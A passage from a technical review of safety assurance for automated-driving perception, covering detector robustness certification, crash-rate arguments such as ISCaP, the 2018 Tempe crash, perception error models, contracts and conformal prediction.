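Chandorkar and colleagues found that, under attack, the detector with the best clean score lost over 80% of its average precision for the people most at risk, so high ordinary recall doesn't mean certified recall will be high. An attack without access to the detector's internals, however, lowered average precision by less than 3%. Objects within 20 m were about as vulnerable to shifted points as those 35 to 50 m away. A company therefore can't skip certification at short range on the grounds that people there return plenty of points.

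Some attacks fall outside any realistic perturbation set. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) used Waymo recordings to simulate interference that removes 90 to 100% of the LiDAR points in a sector around a vehicle. When the whole sector was empty, each of the nine detectors missed the target in at least 94% of cases. Detectors that combine several sweeps did better when some points remained. At 90% removal, the best missed half of the targets and the worst missed 77%. To protect against this kind of interference, a company needs a second type of sensor or a way to detect that part of the scene has gone blank.

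The same team also simulated false points that imitate a vehicle, and up to 54% of these phantoms produced a detection. A certificate whose *φ* requires a box around a real pedestrian doesn't limit false detections. Limiting them would require a separate property, such as the absence of any box in an empty stretch of road.

### Running cost

A certificate from median smoothing applies only to the smoothed detector, so the car has to run that version. The company can certify it in advance. One rotation scenario requires 600 × 1,000 = 600,000 runs of the detector. If each run takes 20 ms, one scenario takes 3.3 hours and 62 scenarios take almost nine days on one processor. The company has to repeat the certification for each new software version, but it can spread the work over many machines.

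The computing time in the car is harder to accept. Smoothed detection needs many runs for every output, although Huang and colleagues call it efficient. With 100 noisy copies per sweep and 20 ms per run, one processor needs two seconds to process a single sweep. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 m in that time. Twenty processors could keep up with ten sweeps a second, but they would finish each sweep 0.1 s after it arrived instead of 0.02 s, which adds about 1 m to the stopping distance.

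Using fewer copies makes the output vary more. The theorem describes the exact median of the full distribution, but the median of 100 copies usually lies somewhere between that distribution's 40th and 60th percentiles. To allow for this, the company could certify the 40th percentile instead, which would lower the certified recall.

### Rounding errors

Mathematical proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round nearly every result. Rounding can cause the verification tool to calculate a bound that is slightly too favourable, and it can cause the detector's output to differ slightly from that of the network in the proof. A tool is floating-point sound if its bounds remain valid despite its own rounding. PyRAT, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, has this property according to its developers.

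The margin matters most when a detector runs in a low-precision number format. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0005 apart, and errors build up over the many operations in a network. A proof in exact arithmetic that the confidence never falls below 0.5003 is therefore weak evidence that a 16-bit version stays above 0.5. Rounding causes a further problem in the many LiDAR detectors that first sort points into a grid, because it can move a point into a neighbouring cell and noticeably change the network's input.

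Median smoothing has an advantage here because it needs only the detector's outputs, so the company can run the noisy samples on the exact software and hardware that will be in the car. For methods that analyse the network's layers, the company can ask for a tool that is sound under floating-point arithmetic, require a margin above the threshold and rerun a sample of frames on the car's computer.

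The tool may also contain a bug. The 2025 contest included SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. A tool that reports a proof for any of them is almost certainly faulty. A company could run the same test on the exact version of the tool that produced its certificates and include the result with them in the safety case.

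## From missed frames to a failed encounter

A single missed frame rarely causes a crash, because the tracker keeps estimating an object's position through short gaps in detection. To calculate a crash rate from a miss rate per frame, a company has to work out which sequences of misses are dangerous, how often the detector produces them, and how often the car is in a situation where they matter. Salay and colleagues call their template for this calculation the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

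### Hazardous misperception patterns

ISCaP takes its hazards from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle. For each hazard that perception errors can cause, engineers define a hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, a car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. A sequence of errors is dangerous if the detector misses or mislocates the approaching car for long enough that the waiting car turns in front of it.

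Write $H_i$ for the scenario and $M_i$ for the dangerous sequences. The probability that a given frame is the moment of such a crash is then

$$P(\text{crash from pattern } i)=\underbrace{P(\text{crash}\mid M_i,H_i)}_{\text{crash rate}}\times\underbrace{P(M_i\mid H_i)}_{\text{pattern rate}}\times\underbrace{P(H_i)}_{\text{exposure}}.$$

Only the pattern rate depends directly on the detector, so a company that retrains its detector can usually keep the other two factors. The product is valid only if $M_i$ contains every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in the scenario. That is a separate claim, and simulated encounters can provide some of the evidence for it.

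The company defines its patterns so that they don't overlap, adds up the results for all of them, and includes an allowance for unlisted hazards. For the allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of the situations that precede crashes. The list covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, leaving 0.6% for the allowance. This works only if driverless cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

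Dangerous sequences are usually too rare to measure directly, so engineers split the pattern rate by conditions $C_j$ that affect perception but not the way the car drives, such as rain, low sun or a crowded scene:

$$P(M_i\mid H_i)=\sum_j P(M_i\mid H_i,C_j)\,P(C_j\mid H_i).$$

For each condition, they then express the pattern rate in terms of single-frame errors, which they can measure on a test set. They count only the errors that matter for the hazard. For example, if the hazard is a stopped car ahead, a missed van on the other side of the street doesn't count.

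### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern with PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector. Their car approaches a stationary car at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s). Braking comfortably at 2.01 m/s², it needs 30.7 m to stop, and it should leave a gap of 4 m. It therefore begins to brake 34.7 m away and stops 5.5 seconds later, or 55 frames at ten frames a second.

If the tracker loses the stationary car during the approach, the ADS stops braking and may accelerate. Salay and colleagues found from physics and simulation that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 s and begins 19.65 m from the stationary car, when the approaching car has slowed to 7.9 m/s. If the approaching car accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 s, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left. It then needs 15.4 m to stop at its maximum braking of 2.86 m/s², so any longer interruption would cause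 a crash.

An interruption of 0.48 s takes up five frames. The tracker first has to lose the car, which takes nine misses in a row, so a crash requires at least 14. Salay and colleagues define the pattern as 14 or more misses in any order. Many such sequences are harmless, but they set the crash rate to 1 anyway. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability *p*, and misses are independent, the pattern rate is at most

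$$B(p)=\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}.$$

They measured *p* on frames with a car ahead from KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m as crowded. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, $m + 2.58\sqrt{m(1-m)/N}$, where *m* is the miss rate measured on *N* frames.

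| Step | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate, *p* | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Pattern rate, *B(p)* | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the overall pattern rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to an overall pattern rate of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stationary car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m. Since the autonomous vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame, about one frame in 450 ends such an encounter, which gives an exposure of 0.0022. The result is 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

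### One crash in 125 hours

That figure is a probability per frame, which Salay and colleagues don't convert to an hourly rate. At 36,000 frames an hour, it comes to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one about every 125 hours. Counting encounters gives the same rate, because the car passes 80 intersections an hour and the probability of a crash at each is up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵.

In 125 hours the car drives 5,000 km, so the bound corresponds to about 320 crashes per million miles. The sample claim for a whole vehicle, quoted at the beginning, allowed 89. The figure of 320 is an upper bound for one academic detector with no other sensor, not a forecast. Reading 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ as an hourly rate would understate the hourly bound by a factor of 36,000.

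### Sixty-seven crowded frames

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound because the sample was small, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there than in normal scenes. The detector had three misses in 67 crowded frames, a rate of 0.045, and allowing for sampling error raises the upper bound on that rate to 0.110. *B(p)* is about 20,000 times as large at 0.110 as at 0.045. If 1,479 crowded frames had shown the same miss rate, the upper bound would have been 0.059 and the pattern rate 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

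The margin may even be too small. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider adequate for more than 30 frames. The approximation is poor, however, when there are only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level has an upper limit of 0.154 instead of 0.110. The crowded pattern rate then rises to 0.036, and the overall bound becomes one crash in about eight hours.

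Both intervals also treat every frame as a separate trial, although frames recorded seconds apart can show the same car. The effect can be large. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines whether a confidence threshold that meets a performance target for LiDAR car detection in one condition also meets it in another. The data were sufficient to answer this in most cases when single frames were the unit, but in almost none when whole sequences were. A company that wants a bound on failed encounters therefore has to use the number of encounters, or at least of different cars, as its sample size.

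### Fourteen misses in any order

The pattern ignores the order of the misses, which makes the result much too pessimistic if misses are independent. A tracker that is already following the stationary car loses it only after nine misses in a row. With *p* = 0.067, a run of nine occurs in about one encounter in 800 million, whereas the formula gives a pattern rate of about one in 87,000.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) applies ISCaP to the same scenario with a camera detector, tested on BDD100K, a public set of driving images. It describes the same tracker and the same 14 misses, but makes the more cautious assumption that every missed frame is a crash. With an upper bound of 0.23 on the share of missed frames, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. For PointPillars, the same simplification would raise the bound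 from 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of 700.

The 14-miss rule wouldn't have helped Salvi and colleagues, however. A detector that misses 23% of frames misses 13 out of 55 on average. If misses are independent, it would miss at least 14 in about 40% of encounters, but would miss nine in a row in only about 7 in 100,000. How a failed encounter is defined can therefore change the result by several orders of magnitude for the same detector, so a reviewer should check the definition as carefully as the test data.

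### Cars missed in every frame

All these figures for sequences depend on independence, and Salay and colleagues doubt it themselves. They consider it appropriate for typical cars, but expect that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably go on missing it. Suppose a share *s* of cars is missed in every frame, while misses of the other cars are independent with probability *p′*. The pattern rate becomes

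$$P(M\mid H)=s+(1-s)\,B(p').$$

If *s* is 1%, the pattern rate is at least 0.01, about 870 times the rate for normal scenes. With 80 encounters an hour, the car would crash every 75 minutes.

The test on KITTI could not have revealed this. A measured miss rate of 0.052 is equally consistent with a detector that misses each car 5.2% of the time and one that always misses 1% of cars and misses each of the others 4.2% of the time. To tell the two apart, the company needs recordings that follow each car through a whole approach.

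The difference is clearest when a company starts from a target crash rate and uses it to set requirements for the detector. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a system that detects airport signs while an aircraft taxis. It allows the system to miss a sign in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations, and derives a limit on misses per image from the number of detections needed to confirm a sign.

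For the stationary car, a target of one crash in a million hours allows one failure in 80 million encounters. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 3.8% is low enough, a modest improvement on PointPillars' 5.2%. If the detector always misses some cars, they must make up fewer than one in 80 million cars encountered. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would need about 240 million encounters with different cars and no failure.

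The value of *s* for real detectors is poorly known. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reports that for an offline LiDAR detector, which labels recordings after the drive, 2.05% of vehicle boxes and 2.21% of pedestrian boxes overlapped no prediction. Those figures count boxes in single frames, so they could come from many brief misses or from a few objects that the detector never found. They make 1% a plausible assumption but don't confirm it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) accepts that a perception component may miss an object altogether, and notes that estimating how often a reliable component fails takes a lot of data.

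A better tracker solves only part of the problem. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes a tracker that estimates how detectable each object currently is, so that it can keep tracking an object through a short series of related misses. It can't track an object that the detector has never found.

The same applies to a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. If this happens once every 1,000 hours, as assumed earlier, and 1% of pedestrians wear coats that make the detector miss them in every frame, the car hits a pedestrian once every 100,000 hours. That is 100 times the accepted rate, even if the detector finds everyone else.

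### Mean time between failures

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, offer a simpler way to get from perception errors to crashes. They multiply the rate of serious errors by the share of time in which such an error would cause a collision. For missed vehicles on a motorway, the crash rate and the mean time between failures (MTBF) are

$$\lambda=\sum_i q_i\,\lambda_i\,s_i,\qquad \mathrm{MTBF}=\frac{1}{\lambda},$$

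where $q_i$ is the share of driving time in speed range *i*, $\lambda_i$ is the rate of serious misses at that speed, and $s_i$ is the probability of being in a dangerous situation, such as closing in on a slower car.

The traffic figures come from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Cars were in a dangerous situation 31% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% above 130 km/h. The time-weighted average is 20%, so about one serious miss in five would cause a collision. Human drivers on German motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours. To average even 100,000 hours between such collisions, a car could have only one serious miss every 20,000 hours.

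Oboril and colleagues also applied the model to PointPillars, using 1.4 hours of recordings published by Lyft. They found three serious misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as an error gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second" by mistake) and one collision every 0.4 hours. They expect a production system with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

An acknowledged weakness of counting frames is that a 500-frame miss gets the same weight as 100 five-frame misses. Counting the three events instead raises the mean time between failures (MTBF) from 0.4 to 2.3 hours, but with so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 11 hours.

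The three events lasted 5.7 frames on average, which is more informative than the MTBF. PointPillars had a recall of about 90% here, and if its misses were independent, they would last 1.1 frames on average. Three events are too few to be sure, but they suggest that serious misses come in runs. Such runs are dangerous. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) found in simulation that the longest gap in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection.

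The MTBF model also has no tracker, so a single missed frame in a dangerous situation counts as a collision. It treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, although rain can both cause misses and lengthen the braking distance. ISCaP can represent that link because it measures the pattern rate within each scenario and condition.

### Which numbers a certificate can change

| Number in the stopped-car case | Value | Effect of per-frame certificates |
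|---|---|---|
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 normal, 0.045 crowded | The company can use 1 minus certified recall instead, which is never lower but covers every change in *S(x)* |
| Margin for sampling error | 0.015 normal, 0.065 crowded | None; reducing it takes more independent recordings |
| Step from single misses to the pattern | 14 of 55 frames, independent | For a fully recorded encounter, certificates can replace the independence assumption for changes within *S(x)* |
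| Share of cars missed in every frame | Unknown | None |
| Share of crowded scenes | Up to 0.043 | None |
| Exposure | 0.0022 | None |
| Crash rate given the pattern | 1 | None; it depends on the tracker, planner and brakes |

Putting a certified recall of 0.85 straight into the formula makes *p* at least 0.15 and the pattern rate about 0.03, which is 2,600 times the figure for normal scenes. The rate is higher because the calculation treats every frame without a certificate as a miss, not because the detector has become worse. The calculation also still assumes independence.

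Certificates are more useful if the company certifies whole recorded encounters. Suppose it has all 55 frames of one approach and certifies detection of the stationary car in at least 42 of them. The detector can then miss the car in at most 13 frames, so the 14-miss pattern can't occur. This holds for every combination of changes within *S(x)*, including a disturbance that lasts the entire approach, so the company doesn't have to assume that misses are independent.

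The tracker makes the condition easier to meet, because one certified frame in every nine consecutive frames is enough to keep the track. For the pedestrian who steps out, the company would need three certified frames among the first five. In both cases *φ* has to require a box close enough to the true position for the tracker to link it to the right object.

Such a result still applies only to the recorded encounter. If the recordings include an unusual car that the detector always misses, ordinary recall already shows the problem.

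### The Tempe crash

ISCaP's stopped-car case assumes that once the detector finds a car, the system gets everything else about it right. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how badly that assumption can fail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The table comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had perceived.

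| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (first LiDAR detection) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
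| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the vehicle's path |

The system detected her in good time. The vehicle was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and the formula used earlier gives a stopping distance of 44 m from 45 mph on a dry road. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the road.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why. The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its previous positions. It had recorded the pedestrian moving steadily towards the vehicle's lane, but it ignored that movement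 each time it reclassified her. Piazzoni and colleagues produced a similar failure in simulation, with perfect detection in every frame but frequently lost tracks.

The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

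Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In a simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because that version contained other changes, the simulation can't show how much the tracking history alone would have helped.

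What a certificate would have shown depends on *φ*. If *φ* required only a box of any class at her position, a certificate could have held in frame after frame of the approach to the crash. If *φ* required the label "pedestrian", no frame would have qualified. Measuring ordinary recall on a test set with people pushing bicycles across dark roads could have exposed that weakness.

A certified label can still change from one frame to the next. At 45 mph a vehicle moves 2 m in the tenth of a second between sweeps, so the next point cloud lies far outside a perturbation set that allows each point to move 2 cm. To cover the Tempe crash, a company using ISCaP would have to define another hazardous misperception pattern, in which the label changes too often for the system to predict where a person is going, and then measure how often that pattern occurs in recordings of whole encounters.

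## Perception error models and contracts in closed-loop analysis

The calculations so far treat an encounter as a fixed series of frames. In traffic, each detection or miss can change how the car moves, which changes the frames that follow. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 30 m from a pedestrian. If it brakes at 6 m/s² for the next second, it ends up 19 m away, where the LiDAR described earlier gets about 95 points from an adult. If a miss delays the braking by that second, the car ends up 16 m away and the LiDAR gets about 134 points, so the next detection is easier but the car has less room to stop.

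The harm an error does also depends on distance and speed. A distance estimate that is 2 m too long has no effect when the pedestrian is 80 m away, but it can cause a collision if it delays braking past the last point where the car could have stopped. Recorded frames can't show these consequences, because an error can't change a route the car has already driven. Engineers have two ways to analyze the closed loop. They can inject realistic errors into a simulation and observe how the driving software responds, or they can set a limit on the errors and prove that the car is safe as long as they stay within it.

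### Simulating errors instead of sensors

A perception error model is a statistical model of the difference $\mathcal{E}$ between the true scene *W* and the scene $\tilde W$ that perception reports:

$$\tilde W = W+\mathcal{E}.$$

A driving simulator keeps a list of every road user's exact position. The error model deletes some entries, shifts others and passes the result to the real driving software. This avoids simulating laser pulses or camera images, which takes a lot of computing power and is hard to do realistically.

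Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to real recordings. They replayed 1,000 nuScenes scenes, each 20 seconds long, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared its output with the human annotations. They divided the car's surroundings into 30° sectors and rings 10 m deep, then split each resulting area into four levels of visibility, which makes 480 cells out to 100 m.

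Each cell has seven parameters. Two define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, with the states "missed" and "detected". For example, suppose a missed person stays missed in the next step with probability 0.6, and a detected person becomes missed with probability 0.05. Misses then last 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 steps on average, and the person is missed 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4) = 11% of the time. The other five parameters describe the position error of detected objects as a normal distribution over distance and angle. Many cells contain few examples or none, so the fitting procedure pulls each cell's values towards those of its neighbours, most strongly where data are scarce.

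### A camera that detects pedestrians and nearly hits them

Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo with three versions of the model in SVL, an open-source driving simulator. One version represented a front camera alone, one a LiDAR alone, and one a camera, LiDAR and radar together. In the first scenario a pedestrian walks out in front of the car, in the second the car approaches a slower one from behind, and the third combines the two. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or the other car, which Piazzoni and colleagues consider as serious as a collision.

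| Sensors | Pedestrian | Slower car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. On the real recordings, its detection rate straight ahead fell more slowly with distance than the LiDAR's, so anyone choosing sensors by detection rate might have picked the camera. The camera version failed because its position errors were so large that Apollo didn't predict the collision. The matching rule helped to hide these errors by counting a reported object as a detection if it lay within 10 m of the real one.

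The third column shows an effect of the loop. Adding a second obstacle made the camera-equipped car safer, because Apollo drove more slowly.

With no close calls in 500 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Supporting the earlier collision target of one failure in 10,000 encounters would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A simulator can do that many runs, but repeating the same scenario with the same fitted parameters doesn't make those parameters more accurate.

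Position errors did much less harm in the 2020 simulations that Piazzoni and colleagues ran with hand-made error models. Random errors with a standard deviation of up to 12% in distance and 1.5° in direction made little difference to safety when a pedestrian crossed the road. One possible reason is that those errors averaged zero, so they partly cancelled out from frame to frame, whereas a model fitted to real data can include a constant offset. In another test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, an older version of Apollo failed even with perfect perception, a failure that no detector requirement or certificate could have fixed.

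In tests with a vehicle ahead, the 2020 study found that long gaps in detection matter more than the overall detection rate, and that raising the rate above about 75% brought no further benefit. Control theory can explain why long gaps are so harmful.

### Stability when detections come and go

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, include missed detections and noise in the equations of motion. The misses follow a continuous-time Markov chain, starting and ending at random times with fixed average rates. The noise is a Wiener process, the running total of many small, independent random steps. Yan and colleagues ask whether the deviation from the desired gap and speed stays bounded on average.

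Write $A_i$ for the matrix that describes how the deviation evolves under the controller in mode *i* (detected or missed), and $q_{ij}$ for the rate of switching from mode *i* to mode *j*, with $q_{ii}$ equal to minus the total rate of leaving mode *i*. The average squared deviation stays bounded if there are positive definite matrices $P_i$ for which

$$A_i^{\mathsf T}P_i+P_iA_i+\sum_j q_{ij}P_j<0\quad\text{for every mode } i,$$

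where "< 0" means negative definite. The $P_i$ weight the deviation differently in each mode, and the condition requires the weighted square to shrink on average in both, once possible switches are taken into account.

With a single number in place of the matrices, the condition becomes easy to read. Let the deviation shrink at rate *c* while the car detects the object and grow at rate *b* during a miss. Misses start at rate *λ* and end at rate *μ*. The condition is then

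$$\mu>2b\quad\text{and}\quad \lambda b<c\,(\mu-2b).$$

In the milder of the two settings that Yan and colleagues simulated, *λ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 4 per second, so a miss lasts 0.25 s on average and misses fill 11% of the time. If *b* is 1 per second, any *c* above 0.25 keeps the average squared deviation bounded. If misses were ten times rarer and ten times longer, they would still fill 11% of the time, but *μ* would be 0.4, less than 2*b*. The average squared deviation would then grow without limit, however quickly the controller corrected it between misses.

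Yan and colleagues compared four controllers that follow a car ahead. In their harsher setting, where that car is missed 43% of the time, only the controller they had designed with this kind of condition kept the gap stable. However, their model is easier than real traffic because the controller loses the distance to the car during a miss but still receives a noisy estimate of its relative speed. A perception system would have no earlier observations from which to estimate the speed of someone who has just stepped out from behind a van. Yan and colleagues also assume that the switching rates are known, but point out that these may change with weather, traffic and light.

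Stability also doesn't rule out collisions. If the desired gap is 5 m and the average squared deviation is 1 m², the deviation can still reach 5 m with a probability of up to 4% at any moment.

A companion paper, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, applies a similar test in discrete time steps and adds a bounded bias, such as one caused by a miscalibrated sensor. In its example, misses take up 40% of the time, and a car controlled by a standard car-following model hits the car ahead in some runs. But each time step lasts only 0.01 s, and the average miss lasts 0.033 s. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second can't have a miss that short, because each missed sweep leaves a gap of at least 0.1 s.

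### Misses while braking

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) study where a missed hazard does most harm, without modeling individual frames. Their car is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, driving fast or slowly, and braking or not. They took the transition rates between these states from recordings of human drivers. Whenever the car enters a braking state, there is a fixed probability that perception initially misses the hazard and detects it late, perhaps too late to prevent a crash.

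When perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 in every braking state, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1%, and that of a minor one was 0.12%. Both were about ten times lower when perception overlooked one hazard in 10,000. Misses at high speed between intersections did the most harm, followed by misses at high speed in intersections. At low speed, misses in intersections did more harm than misses between them. Popov and colleagues conclude that a developer should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

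That advice doesn't apply to pedestrians. Popov and colleagues consider only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles, and set the limit between slow and fast at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car in the street example drives at 50 km/h, so its collision with the pedestrian would count as minor. In these experiments, perception also eventually finds every hazard it overlooks, after 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average. The model would need another state for people the detector never finds.

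### A contract for one braking car

A simulation samples the errors that might occur. A perception contract instead states a limit on the errors, dependent on the vehicle's state, and asks for a proof that the car is safe for every error within the limit. Write *s* for the true state, *e* for the environment (rain, fog, light), and *p(s, e)* for what perception reports. The contract assigns a set of permitted reports *M(s)* to each state. Let *R* be a set of safe states, *u* the controller and *f* the function that gives the next state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things:

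- **Conformance:** $p(s,e)\in M(s)$ for every state *s* in *R* and every environment *e* that the contract covers.
- **Sufficiency** (they call it correctness): $f(s,u(y))\in R$ for every *s* in *R* and every report *y* in *M(s)*.

If sufficiency and conformance both hold and the car starts in *R*, it stays in *R*. Engineers can prove sufficiency on paper or with software because it concerns the controller and the brakes. Conformance concerns the real detector in real weather.

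Suppose a car approaches a stationary pedestrian at 50 km/h. It estimates the distance ten times a second, and once an estimate is *D* or less, it brakes fully until it stops. Braking starts 0.5 s after the sweep that triggers it and slows the car at 6 m/s², so the car travels 23.0 m between that sweep and stopping. The contract allows each estimate to be wrong by up to 5% of the true distance *d*.

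In the worst case every estimate is 5% too long. The car then brakes at the first sweep in which 1.05*d* is at most *D*. It moves 1.4 m between sweeps, so that sweep may come when the pedestrian is only *D*/1.05 − 1.4 m away. With *v* for speed, Δ for the time between sweeps, *t* for the delay and *a* for the deceleration, the contract is sufficient if

$$\frac{D}{1.05}-v\Delta\ \ge\ vt+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

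which gives a threshold *D* of at least 25.7 m. If the estimates are 5% too short instead, the car brakes up to 27.1 m away and stops 4 m early.

The contract also has to limit misses, since each missed sweep costs another 1.4 m.

| Longest run of misses allowed | Smallest safe threshold *D* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 m |
| 2 | 28.6 m |
| 5 | 33.0 m |

If the company chooses 25.7 m and the real error is 10%, the car may brake about 1 m too late and hit the pedestrian at 13 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same threshold would let the car stop in time even if its estimates were twice the true distance. A contract that depends on the state can allow larger errors where they are safe. With a single limit for all speeds and distances, the detector has to meet the strictest requirement everywhere, including places where it can't and doesn't need to.

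### Lane keeping and landing

Miao and colleagues describe an earlier lane-keeping study in which the researchers built a contract from driving data and used program analysis to prove that the car stays in its lane for every perception output the contract permits. They could only test on data whether the perception system meets the contract, because the camera's output depends on the environment in ways that nobody can write down.

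*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) inverts the perception contract for a quadcopter that has to land on a small pad. The inverse contract takes the pad's reported position and returns a region that should contain the true one. An ordinary contract, which gives the permitted reports for each true position, can't be looked up in flight because the pad's true position is unknown. A neural network learns the regions from pairs of reported and true positions. Its training penalises large regions, because a region covering the whole room would always be correct but wouldn't help the quadcopter land.

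The true position lay outside the region in less than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely when it used the regions, and the baseline that ignored them failed. The camera takes 60 images a second, so at a rate of 0.2% the true position would fall outside the region about once every eight seconds if errors were independent. Sun and colleagues also worked in a room where a motion-capture system supplied the true positions, and city streets have no such system.

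### Conformal prediction

A common way to put a number on conformance is conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a limit for the next one. Suppose a company has recorded 99 encounters and noted the largest distance error in each. It sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest, say 1.1 m. With probability at least 95%, the largest error in the next encounter will be no more than 1.1 m. In general, for *N* encounters and a permitted failure probability *α*, the limit is the error with rank

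$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

A limit of 1.1 m satisfies the 5% contract from 23 m outwards, which is the range that matters in the braking example.

The method makes no assumption about the detector or the shape of the error distribution, but it does assume that the 100 encounters are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Summer recordings and a November drive together violate this assumption, as do successive frames of one encounter.

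The 95% is also an average over all encounters. If one pedestrian in twenty wears a dark coat, the limit could be wrong for all of them and the guarantee would still hold. A lower failure probability also requires more data. For one in 10,000, the company needs at least 9,999 encounters, because with fewer the rank exceeds *N* and the method gives no finite limit.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) make the error limits depend on the vehicle's state. They divide the state space into regions and give each region a share of *α*. For each region, they take the largest error from each recorded run that passes through it and compute a conformal limit from these values. They then calculate every state the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the limits. With probability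 at least 1 − *α*, the real vehicle stays within the calculated states for the whole run.

One of their test cases is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses LiDAR to take a corner between walls. Its errors are largest near the corner, so the error limits are wide there and narrow on the straight. With a 95% target, the analysis guaranteed a distance of about 21 cm from the walls, compared with 20 cm when the limits varied with time instead of position. The area of the reachable states was almost the same for both methods. In a simpler task with camera images, making the limits depend on position reduced the reachable states by 21%. The proofs for the racing car took around 200 hours of computation for five seconds of driving.

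Geng and colleagues bound errors in the car's own position and heading relative to its route. A missed pedestrian has no position error to measure, so a company would have to treat misses separately, for instance by bounding the longest run of misses in each encounter. The guarantee also depends on the controller. If the company makes the planner brake later, the car passes through different states, and the old recordings are no longer exchangeable with new drives.

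### Correcting perception while driving

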